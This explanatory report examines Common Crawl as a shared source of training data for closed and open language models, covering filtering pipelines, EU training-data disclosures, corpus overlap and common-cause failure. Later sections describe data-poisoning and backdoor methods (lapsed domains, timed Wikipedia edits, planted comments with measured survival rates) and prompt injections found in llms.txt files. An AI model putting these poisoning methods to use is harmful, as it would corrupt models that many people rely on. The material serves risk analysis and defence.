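# Shared web training data as a common point of failure for closed and open AI models

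## What is Common Crawl, and what is a common-mode vulnerability?

Given a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). By doing this repeatedly, it can write an essay, a translation or software. Models learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the public web. Rival companies often start from the same pages, in many cases from the same free archive published by a small nonprofit called Common Crawl.

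A single event on the public web might damage models from two rival companies. It could be an attack, in which someone plants text for models to learn from, or an ordinary mistake that thousands of websites have copied. A bank that buys models from two suppliers does so partly because it expects one to keep working when the other goes wrong. That expectation is sound only if the two models go wrong for different reasons.

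### How developers train and release models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through a huge corpus, usually once or a few times, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody labels the text as true or false, so the model learns to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. Post-training comes later and uses far less data. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and people rate its output, until it behaves like an assistant rather than a raw text predictor.

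Developers also differ in what they release. The weights of a closed model stay private, and people can use it only through its developer's own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models simply "open", but the weights reveal little about the training data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, two popular open-weight families, did not publish the pretraining data. The developer of an open-data model also publishes the training corpus, so outsiders can search it for a suspicious page. These labels describe what outsiders can see, not where the text came from, and a closed model and an open-data model may have learned from the same web page.

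### The archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. The fullest account of the organisation is *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, for which Baack, a Mozilla Foundation researcher, interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer in 2023. Elbaz had joined Google when it bought his advertising company, and he left worried that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He meant Common Crawl to give small companies and researchers the kind of web data that only large search engines had. For most of its history, its users were academics. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the organisation had one employee and Elbaz was its only funder.

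The archive now holds over 300 billion pages, by Common Crawl's own count, and Amazon hosts it for free. It consists of separate datasets, called snapshots, released roughly once a month. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, the latest snapshot contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, fetched between November 6 and 19, and totals 382 tebibytes uncompressed. About 768 million of the addresses were new. The crawler had visited the other two-thirds before, so a page that stays online at a well-known site can appear in many snapshots.

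A Common Crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers a very small share of the internet and that calling it a copy of the internet, as people sometimes do, is "absolutely not true." The crawler takes only a sample of pages from each site and mostly skips images and PDFs. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs on machines in the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve them the English version. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and the New York Times and a growing number of other publishers now do too. In June 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reported that the trade group Digital Content Next had sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop scraping and remove protected material already in its datasets. If the demand succeeds, the archive will lose professionally edited news,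 and more of what remains will come from sites that have not objected.

Common Crawl makes little attempt to judge what it collects. Its director thinks downstream users should sort the content themselves, since a researcher measuring hate speech in a country, for example, needs it to be in the data. Spam is the main exception. Networks of linked junk pages can trap a crawler until they make up most of a snapshot, so staff intervene manually to prevent this.

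### From raw crawl to training corpus

Because of this policy, raw snapshots are full of menus, cookie notices, error messages, gibberish, pornography and copies of the same article from hundreds of sites. Training on that material makes models worse, so developers filter the snapshots first to produce a derived corpus. Many developers use a corpus that someone else has filtered. Baack found that developers repeatedly reuse a handful of filtered versions, and that one research group included Common Crawl text in its corpus partly because leaving it out would have spoiled comparisons with earlier models.

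FineWeb is a good corpus to follow through the process because Hugging Face, the company that made it, published the code and tested each step. To evaluate a new rule, the company trained small models that were identical except for their data and compared them on eight standard benchmarks. It kept a rule if the scores went up and the rule didn't remove too much text. It trained more than 70 models this way.

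**Page selection.** Common Crawl makes the first selection, before Hugging Face is involved. Since 2017 it has ranked web domains mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others through links. In the standard definition, each other domain adds 1/d to the score, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from it to the domain being scored. A domain with direct links from three domains, and with four more two links away, scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Higher-scoring domains are more likely to appear in a snapshot, and more of their pages are included. The crawler also favours addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. It has no fixed minimum score. It works from a database that held 25 billion addresses in August 2023 and stops when it reaches a monthly quota.

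Common Crawl offers both the raw HTML of each page and a plain-text version. The plain-text version keeps too many menus and other clutter, so the FineWeb team extracted the main text from the HTML with an open-source tool, trafilatura. Models trained on the result did clearly better than models trained on Common Crawl's plain text.

The team next used a blocklist to remove adult sites and a small classifier to estimate each page's language, keeping pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. They then filtered pages by length, repetition and similar features, using thresholds from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model. About 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots remained.

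**Deduplication.** The web repeats itself constantly, and exact matching misses a copy with one altered sentence. Penedo and colleagues used a technique called MinHash, which compares short fingerprints. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns every run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents share that smallest number equals the fraction s of their distinct runs that they have in common. FineWeb's version repeats this with 112 different functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in any one group. The probability of a match is therefore

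1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is over 99.9% for documents that share nine-tenths of their runs, about 77% at three-quarters, and only about 5% at one-half. One random member of each cluster of duplicates survives.

The team first tried to remove duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, this had discarded about 90% of the text, and the remaining tenth was worse than the discarded text, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. It seems that good pages tend to stay online and get crawled repeatedly. So the team removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. An attacker therefore gains little by posting the same text on a thousand pages in one month, since close copies mostly collapse into one. But a single page that stays up for years can remain in the dataset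 once for every snapshot that contains it, up to 96 times.

The team then borrowed most of the filters from C4, an older corpus that Google researchers made from one 2019 snapshot. These filters drop, for example, pages containing a curly bracket (usually a sign of code) or the filler phrase "lorem ipsum". The team left out C4's strictest rule, which deletes every line without closing punctuation, because it removed around 30% of all tokens. Instead, they added three milder rules that target pages with few punctuated lines, many repeated lines or mostly very short lines. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, had 15 trillion tokens in its 2024 release, enough by the usual rule of thumb to train a model with more than 500 billion parameters.

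**Quality classifier.** FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus, adds one more stage to FineWeb's filtering, which other developers also use in various forms. The team had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier that needs much less compute to imitate the scores, and ran it over all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. A small model trained on those tokens got 57% on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on plain FineWeb. Llama 3's scores therefore influence what other models learn when they train on FineWeb-Edu.

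These steps filter pages by punctuation, repetition, language and, in the last stage, resemblance to teaching material. None of them checks whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it, so a false claim in tidy paragraphs on a well-linked site faces the same tests as a true one. The corpora also share filtering methods. FineWeb's recipe combines thresholds from MassiveText, rules from C4 and a basic setup from RefinedWeb, a corpus made for the Falcon models. Teams working independently can therefore start with the same snapshots and discard the same kinds of page.

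### Failing together

A common-mode vulnerability is a weakness in a shared input that can make supposedly separate systems fail at once. It differs from a monoculture, in which many users or decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models and so can fail together. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants one variety of a crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. A market with twenty models from twenty companies and no dominant product would still have a common-mode vulnerability if all twenty models learned from the same bad pages.

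Reliability engineers have worried about this for decades, usually under the name "common cause failure". In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed at all, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed from it. He remarks that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities. In one of his examples, a vessel has two pressure sensors in case one breaks. But if both take their reading through one pipe fitting and the fitting clogs, both miss the high pressure, and the second sensor provides no extra protection. For language models, the root cause might be a planted page, and the coupling factor would be that two developers took it from the same snapshot and it passed both sets of filters.

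How much does a shared cause matter if it is rare? The beta-factor model, the most commonly used model of common cause failure, gives a quick answer. Suppose each of k systems fails with probability p. Split p into two parts: a share β of it comes from a cause common to all the systems, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes particular to each. The common cause strikes with probability βp and takes out every system when it does. Otherwise, all k systems have to fail separately, each with probability (1 − β)p. Adding the two routes together gives

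P(all k fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

(It is an approximation because it counts twice the very rare case in which both things happen.)

Suppose each model fails on 1 question in 100 (p = 0.01), a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), and a user consults three models (k = 3). The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007, so the chance that all three models fail is about one in a thousand. If the models were fully independent, that chance would be 0.01³, or one in a million. Sharing a cause for a tenth of their failures therefore makes joint failure about a thousand times more likely.

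Adding models barely helps after that. With ten models, the chance of a joint failure is still one in a thousand, because the first term doesn't contain k. Reducing β helps, but slowly. At β = 0.01 the chance is about one in ten thousand, still a hundred times the figure for independent failures.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real language model, but a β of 0.1 is plausible by engineering standards. Rausand notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals, so 0.1 is at the top of the sensor range. Engineers have also applied the model to software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it for digital control systems, where the concern is that several software components will fail at the same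 time.

The beta-factor model makes simplifications that matter for language models. It assumes that the shared cause affects every system or none, whereas a bad page might get into two corpora out of five and noticeably affect only one of the resulting models. It also treats the systems as identical and doesn't account for timing. Rausand describes a room full of gas detectors in which rising humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but not on the same day. Models that different companies train in different months are probably more like those detectors than like the two sensors on the clogged fitting. The formula also needs a value for β, which can't be determined from a shared input alone. Two developers can have shared exposure because they use exactly the same snapshots, and β could still be close to zero if the models rarely go wrong because of them. Showing shared failure requires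 evidence about how the models behave.

### What can travel through shared data

Data poisoning and systematic bias can both reach several models this way. In data poisoning, someone deliberately places text where developers will collect it, in order to change how a model behaves. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the changed behaviour appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Systematic bias is a lasting skew or error in the data, which may be unintentional. Penedo and colleagues found a mild case in their own corpus, where words such as "man" and "christian" are overrepresented and religious words appear in phrases like "christian dating", presumably because the web has many dating sites.

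The difference between bias and poisoning affects how well the arithmetic above applies. A bias is always present and usually spread over many pages, so a fixed probability of failure describes it reasonably well. It also leaves visible traces that an auditor can count. A poisoner chooses the target and, with a backdoor, the moment of failure, so every model that learned the trigger could fail at the same time. A poisoner can also read the published filter rules and write text that passes them. Researchers have run many experiments to measure how much planted text it takes to change a model.

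Hostile text gets into the archive. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files that websites publish specifically for AI systems to read. A plugin produced two-thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads the page. These instructions target models in use, and their presence in a snapshot doesn't mean that any developer trained on them or that they had an effect.

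A lot of text falls somewhere between an attack and an accident. Common Crawl's blog has urged businesses to make sure their content "exists in AI training datasets" so that assistants will mention them. A firm that follows this advice wants to influence models but not break them. If it exaggerates what its product can do and enough sites repeat the claim, several companies' models may repeat it too.

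## Which closed and open models are trained on Common Crawl?

OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed training closed models on Common Crawl, and Mistral and MiniMax have confirmed the same for open-weight models. Google, Meta, SpacexAI (formerly xAI) and DeepSeek also use public web text but do not name any dataset, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, came through Common Crawl. Most of this information dates from the summer of 2026, when European regulators gained the power to fine developers who do not disclose their training data.

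### The European disclosures

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a standardized summary of the model's training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the rules, which also cover open-source models, although the Act exempts those from some other documentation requirements. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

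In the form's section on public datasets, a developer has to name each "large" dataset and can describe the rest in general terms. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reprints the official definition, under which a dataset is large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text, that the developer used, measured after filtering. The form gives Common Crawl snapshots as an example of a public dataset.

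OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, in a single sentence, and the disclosure also covers later releases in the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and its summary for GPT-5.2 contain the same sentence. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from several public repositories, "notably including Common Crawl", along with specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face that Anthropic does not name.

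Two developers of open-weight models also report training on Common Crawl. The Chinese company MiniMax lists it as a source for its M3 model, and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists it for Ministral 3 8B. The law has led Mistral to disclose information that it otherwise withholds. A page on its help site titled *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets?* says that the company does not, to protect its intellectual property.

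The other large developers filled in the same box without naming any dataset. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes public datasets from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Google's summary of the same title for Gemma 4, its open-weight family, repeats the phrase. Under large public datasets, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists material from publicly available sources on the internet. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the closed model Muse Spark, lists a mix of public data, licensed data and posts from Facebook and Instagram. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) is no more specific in the model card for its open-weight V4 models, dividing the pretraining data into public information from the internet and licensed datasets.

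| Model | Release | Public sources the developer names | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | Common Crawl | Snapshots, share of the corpus, names of smaller public datasets, sites its crawler visited |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | Common Crawl; GitHub and Hugging Face as platforms | Snapshots, share, names of the datasets from those platforms, sites crawled |
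| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | Closed | None, only sectors | All dataset names, sites crawled |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (SpacexAI) | Closed | No dataset; posts on X | All dataset names, most sites crawled |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | No dataset; public Facebook and Instagram posts | All dataset names, sites crawled |
| Ministral 3 8B (Mistral AI) | Open-weight | Common Crawl | Snapshots, share, sites crawled, even the crawler's name |
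| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | Open-weight | Common Crawl | Snapshots, share, sites crawled |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open-weight | None, only sectors | All dataset names, sites crawled |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek, model card) | Open-weight | None | All dataset names |

The table shows no clear link between releasing a model's weights and disclosing the use of Common Crawl. Two of the closed developers name Common Crawl and three don't, and the open-weight models split evenly. A blank is very weak evidence that a developer didn't use it. Google used the archive to build C4, but it hasn't disclosed whether, or how heavily, it used it for Gemini.

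### What the summaries leave out

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these documents and grades them using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By August 7 the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

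The lab's most relevant complaint is that most developers say they used Common Crawl but don't say which snapshots. Snapshots are public and dated, so anyone who knew which ones a developer used could download them and check whether a particular page was available to that developer before filtering. Without the dates, an investigator who finds a poisoned page in the archive can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic, both or neither had it.

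The lab also found that no developer had listed the specific websites its crawlers visited. The Commission's notice seems to call for such a list, which a footnote describes as the domain names in the top 10% by volume of scraped content, or for smaller firms the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. But the main text specifies "summarised narrative form", and developers have taken that as permission to use phrases like "document-hosting and sharing services".

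These grades are a poor guide to which models share training data. The lab gave Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, even though OpenAI named Common Crawl and Google named no datasets. The lab grades the whole form, largely from the point of view of copyright holders and others who might want to enforce their rights, so naming one dataset has little effect on the grade.

In August, MiniMax's was the only Chinese summary the lab could find. Its list now also includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, although DeepSeek's got a D+ on both measures. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, appear in neither the graded nor the missing summaries. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports a search that found no summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but notes that the duty applies only if Moonshot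 placed the model on the EU market. OpenAI's customers currently know more about the web data behind its closed flagship than about the data behind GPT-OSS, its open-weight model, whose summary the lab lists as missing.

Developers can defend secrecy about training data on security as well as commercial grounds. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's answers to a university index of AI companies' openness. Google declined to name its largest public datasets, saying that detailed reporting could "facilitate data poisoning". Knowing which sites a developer trusts would help an attacker. The risk of poisoning is a weaker reason to withhold which snapshots a finished model was trained on, because those are already fixed, and an attacker who knows that Common Crawl is popular can target the next snapshot without Google's help. Withholding them also makes it harder for anyone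 else to trace a problem that has already spread.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements in response, but neither statement names a dataset. Both companies named Common Crawl to the EU, which suggests that what developers disclose depends heavily on how the question is worded. The EU form has a box for the names of large public datasets, and developers can be fined for bad answers, whereas a list of categories can satisfy California's requirement for a "high-level summary".

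### How much of a model's text comes from Common Crawl?

For models with open training data, the share that comes from Common Crawl is known. The FineWeb and DCLM corpora consist entirely of Common Crawl text. Li and colleagues built DCLM for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project in which research teams compete to find the best way to filter a fixed pool of web pages. About 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 3 models, come from Common Crawl. The share is lower by tokens, roughly three-quarters, because most of the rest is long PDFs and computer code. The document share is the chance that a randomly chosen document came from the crawl, while the token share measures how much of the training text did.

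Apertus, an open-data model from Switzerland, also depends mostly on the web. In its summary for version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens from public datasets, mainly web documents in over a thousand languages.

A similar distinction explains why people quote two different figures for GPT-3, the 2020 model that made Common Crawl popular with AI developers. Brown and colleagues (2020) listed its ingredients in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI had collected about 499 billion tokens, of which 410 billion were filtered Common Crawl text:

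410 ÷ 499 ≈ 82%

This is the source of the figure of more than 80% in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). That figure is correct for the collection, but OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, so only 60% of the text that GPT-3 saw in training came from Common Crawl. The 60% figure is the better measure of what the model learned from. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them from Common Crawl. That was less than half of what OpenAI had collected there, so a page that survived the filters still had a slightly worse than even chance of reaching the model. Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens in the collection but a 3% weight in the training mix, so the model went through it about three times.

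Baack counted 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% of them had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The figure is a minimum because some developers had already stopped describing their data. Meta still described its data in early 2023, when Touvron and colleagues reported that 67% of the training mix for the first Llama models came from Meta's own filtered version of Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, which is also Common Crawl text. Three years later, Meta's summary for Muse Spark contains no dataset names.

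The share of Common Crawl in any current closed model is unknown. The European form doesn't require it, and the Commission's notice states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources. The 3% rule gives only a loose lower bound. Suppose a model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, 8 trillion of them from public datasets. If Common Crawl is "large" by the official definition, it supplied more than 240 billion tokens (3% of the 8 trillion), or 1.2% of the total. It could also have supplied nearly all 8 trillion, or 40% of the total. Even this range depends on knowing how much of the corpus was public, which no closed developer has disclosed.

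The total size of the training data is almost as unclear, because the form offers only three ranges and the top one, over 10 trillion tokens, has no upper limit. Maynard notes that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, are all listed in that range.

The answer "Common Crawl" is also ambiguous. Under the form's instructions, a filtered version of a public collection doesn't need its own entry, so a developer who downloaded raw snapshots and wrote its own filters could give the same answer as one who used a ready-made derived corpus such as FineWeb. The difference affects shared exposure, because two companies that both adopted FineWeb would have nearly the same pages, whereas two with private filters might have much less in common. Anthropic mentions datasets from Hugging Face, the site that hosts FineWeb. This suggests it may have used FineWeb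 but doesn't establish it, because the site hosts a huge number of other datasets.

### How far do the corpora overlap?

Since closed developers don't publish their filtered text, the best evidence on overlap comes from corpora that anyone can download. DCLM's raw pool covers the snapshots up to the end of 2022, and FineWeb's covers 2013 to 2024, so the two had almost identical raw data for about ten years of the web. Even different snapshots would have had some overlap, since the crawler revisits the same addresses.

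*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study of how sites restrict AI crawlers, compared the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each of three older corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. The three lists contained about 3,950 different domains in total, roughly halfway between the 2,000 they would have contained if identical and the 6,000 if they had no domains in common. Further down the rankings, about 10 million domains appeared in all three corpora.

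That is a lot of overlap for three teams that worked separately, but it counts domains, which are whole websites, and the overlap in individual pages would be lower. Two corpora can both include the same newspaper but share few of its articles, especially if they drew on different years. The domain figure matters to an attacker who controls a popular site or can post on one, while someone who has planted a single page would need the page-level figure.

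#### Shared filters

Corpora are more alike when they use the same tool to turn raw pages into training text, and less alike when they use different ones. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both extract the main text of a page with trafilatura, while DCLM and Dolma 3 use Resiliparse. If one of these tools tends to drop tables or keep the comments under an article, every corpus that relies on it has the same gap or clutter, which corpora using the other tool may avoid. A planted comment could therefore reach one pair of corpora and miss the other, even though all four started from the same page.

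Quality classifiers have a bigger effect because they remove most of the text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which imitates Llama 3, keeps about 9% of FineWeb, and DCLM's keeps about 10% of its pool. Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier to recognise text that resembled either a collection of questions and answers, mostly from GPT-4, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Both classifiers therefore favour explanations, and both get their selection criteria partly from a language model.

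The overlap between two filtered corpora depends heavily on how much their classifiers agree. Suppose two teams start with the same pool and each keeps a tenth of it. If their classifiers chose pages independently, only a tenth of each finished corpus would also be in the other. If the classifiers chose the same pages, the corpora would be identical. The real overlap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu is somewhere in between, and probably well short of complete. When Su and colleagues (2024) built Nemotron-CC, a corpus for NVIDIA, they combined several classifiers, including the ones from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, because a single classifier missed good pages that another would select. Strong filtering by different methods is therefore one of the few things that reduce shared exposure, though no one introduced it for that reason.

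Opt-outs also make the corpora differ. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply website owners' instructions for its crawler, GPTBot, to public web datasets as well. If a newspaper blocks GPTBot but allows Common Crawl, OpenAI should drop the newspaper's pages from Common Crawl's text, while a company with a different policy might keep them. This reduces the overlap in text from publishers who object to AI training, but not from sites whose owners want to be in the training data, including anyone planting text. As opt-outs spread, the text that developers still share will come increasingly from sites that never objected to any of them.

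#### Companies' own crawlers

Every closed developer in the table also collects web pages itself, so a page can reach a model without passing through Common Crawl. The developers describe these crawls in similar terms. OpenAI says its most important domains include academic and patent repositories, government and legal resources, document-sharing services and community sites. Mistral mentions academic and technical repositories, patent portals and government sites, and Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference works, document-sharing sites and mathematics. Some similarity is expected, since they all crawl the same public web and much of its useful text is on well-known sites, but nobody can measure the overlap without lists of domains. Some of it also comes from copying. MiniMax's description of its crawled domains matches OpenAI's almost word for word, so it is weak evidence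 of which sites MiniMax actually crawled.

Anthropic reports crawling the web for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, SpacexAI reports January 2024 to June 2026 for Grok, and MiniMax reports only April to December 2025. A crawler that starts in 2024 can fetch an old page if it is still online, but not one that disappeared in 2019. For pages that have disappeared, these companies need an archive that someone else made, and Common Crawl has the largest free one. Company crawlers might therefore supply more of the recent text and Common Crawl more of the old, which would make the shared dependence strongest for the web of the 2010s. This is an inference from the crawl dates, and developers can also buy old text from private suppliers.

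OpenAI gives a crawling period that began in about 2018 for GPT-5.5 and in about March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra. The second date is more than two years before the company existed, and OpenAI does not explain it. The date may refer to the age of the pages, or OpenAI may have acquired another organisation's crawl. If it acquired a crawl, GPT-6 Astra's training data includes a further collection of old web pages of unknown origin, which other developers may or may not have.

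Google probably needs Common Crawl less than any other company. Its summary for Gemini points to the crawlers that build its search index, which have been visiting the public web since before Common Crawl existed. A bad page can still reach Gemini, because Google's crawlers have very likely also found any page prominent enough for Common Crawl to collect. The main difference is that the page has to get past Google's private filters instead of published ones.

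## Can one campaign put text into many models' training data?

A campaign that plants text on the public web can reach several training corpora at once, even if its organizers don't know who will build them. Simulations suggest that planted text could get through one developer's published filters often enough to matter. Two real campaigns, one by opponents of AI and one by pro-Russian websites, have put pages into Common Crawl. Researchers know much less about what happened to those pages afterwards.

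### Expired domains and timed edits

Early researchers of data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could already alter the training set, and studied what damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to get bad data into a real dataset.

One attack affected image datasets. For reasons of cost and copyright, these often contain captions and web addresses but not the pictures, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. They bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor,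 and counted over 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have tampered with.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. It forbids crawlers on the live site and publishes regular snapshots for download instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot for good. The software copied articles in a predictable order. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles. Most of the other language editions they studied were more exposed, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

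Cryptographic hashes now partly fix the image problem. Six of the datasets come with these fingerprints, which change if a file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any picture that doesn't match. This shrinks the dataset, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. One collection originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report a change to the snapshots.

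Carlini and colleagues also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain trick. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

These fixes don't work for Common Crawl. It stores the pages themselves, so nobody can change one after a snapshot comes out. But a web page can legitimately change in any way between visits, and Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare it with and no moderators to notice a malicious edit.

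### Comment sections

Wikipedia provides only a small part of a modern corpus, about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something far more widespread, the comment sections where strangers can add text to websites they don't control. They estimated the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus, by splitting it into three factors:

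P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. To estimate the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The other two factors required planted text, which the team didn't want to post on real websites because it could have harmed users. Instead, they replaced existing comments in copies of archived pages with short planted passages, averaging about 38 words, and ran the altered pages through the software that Dolma 3's developers published. The planted text remained after extraction in 71.9% of cases. To check that a newly posted comment would behave like one edited into an archived page, they also posted test comments on private copies of a blog site and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted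 text.

Dolma 3's filters then removed most of the pages. The table tracks 190,000 randomly chosen pages through the pipeline, using the rates Graf and colleagues measured.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,338 |
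| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and the whole chain gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival didn't improve significantly. An attacker therefore has little control over whether any single comment gets through but can predict roughly how many will.

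Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner prose. This removes planted backdoors much more effectively than planted propaganda. In the team's tests, the claim that one company was better than its rival survived rewriting in 65% of documents, while a backdoor's trigger phrase survived in about 7% and strings of random characters in about 1%.

#### How large is 0.13%?

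Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the figure for comments is a share of raw crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus, after the filters have discarded most of the crawl. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, up to 2.4% of the finished documents (3.4% × 71.9%) could contain a planted comment. But a campaign would have to reach every page with a comment section, or about 75 million pages in a snapshot the size of November 2026's. The comparison with Wikipedia therefore describes how much text could be planted, which is more than any plausible attacker would plant.

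The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it counts every page that has comments, including those that require an account or have moderators who delete spam. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, the team found that only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion probability to about 0.03%.

The estimate could be too high or too low for other reasons. The filter rates come from a single pipeline, Dolma 3's, and the extraction rate comes from Resiliparse, which DCLM also uses but FineWeb doesn't. The English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, many of which a multilingual corpus such as Apertus would keep. The estimate covers only one snapshot, but a comment that stays online may appear in later ones. It also uses Common Crawl as a proxy for the private crawlers of companies such as OpenAI and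 Google, which may visit different pages and filter them differently.

#### Advertisements

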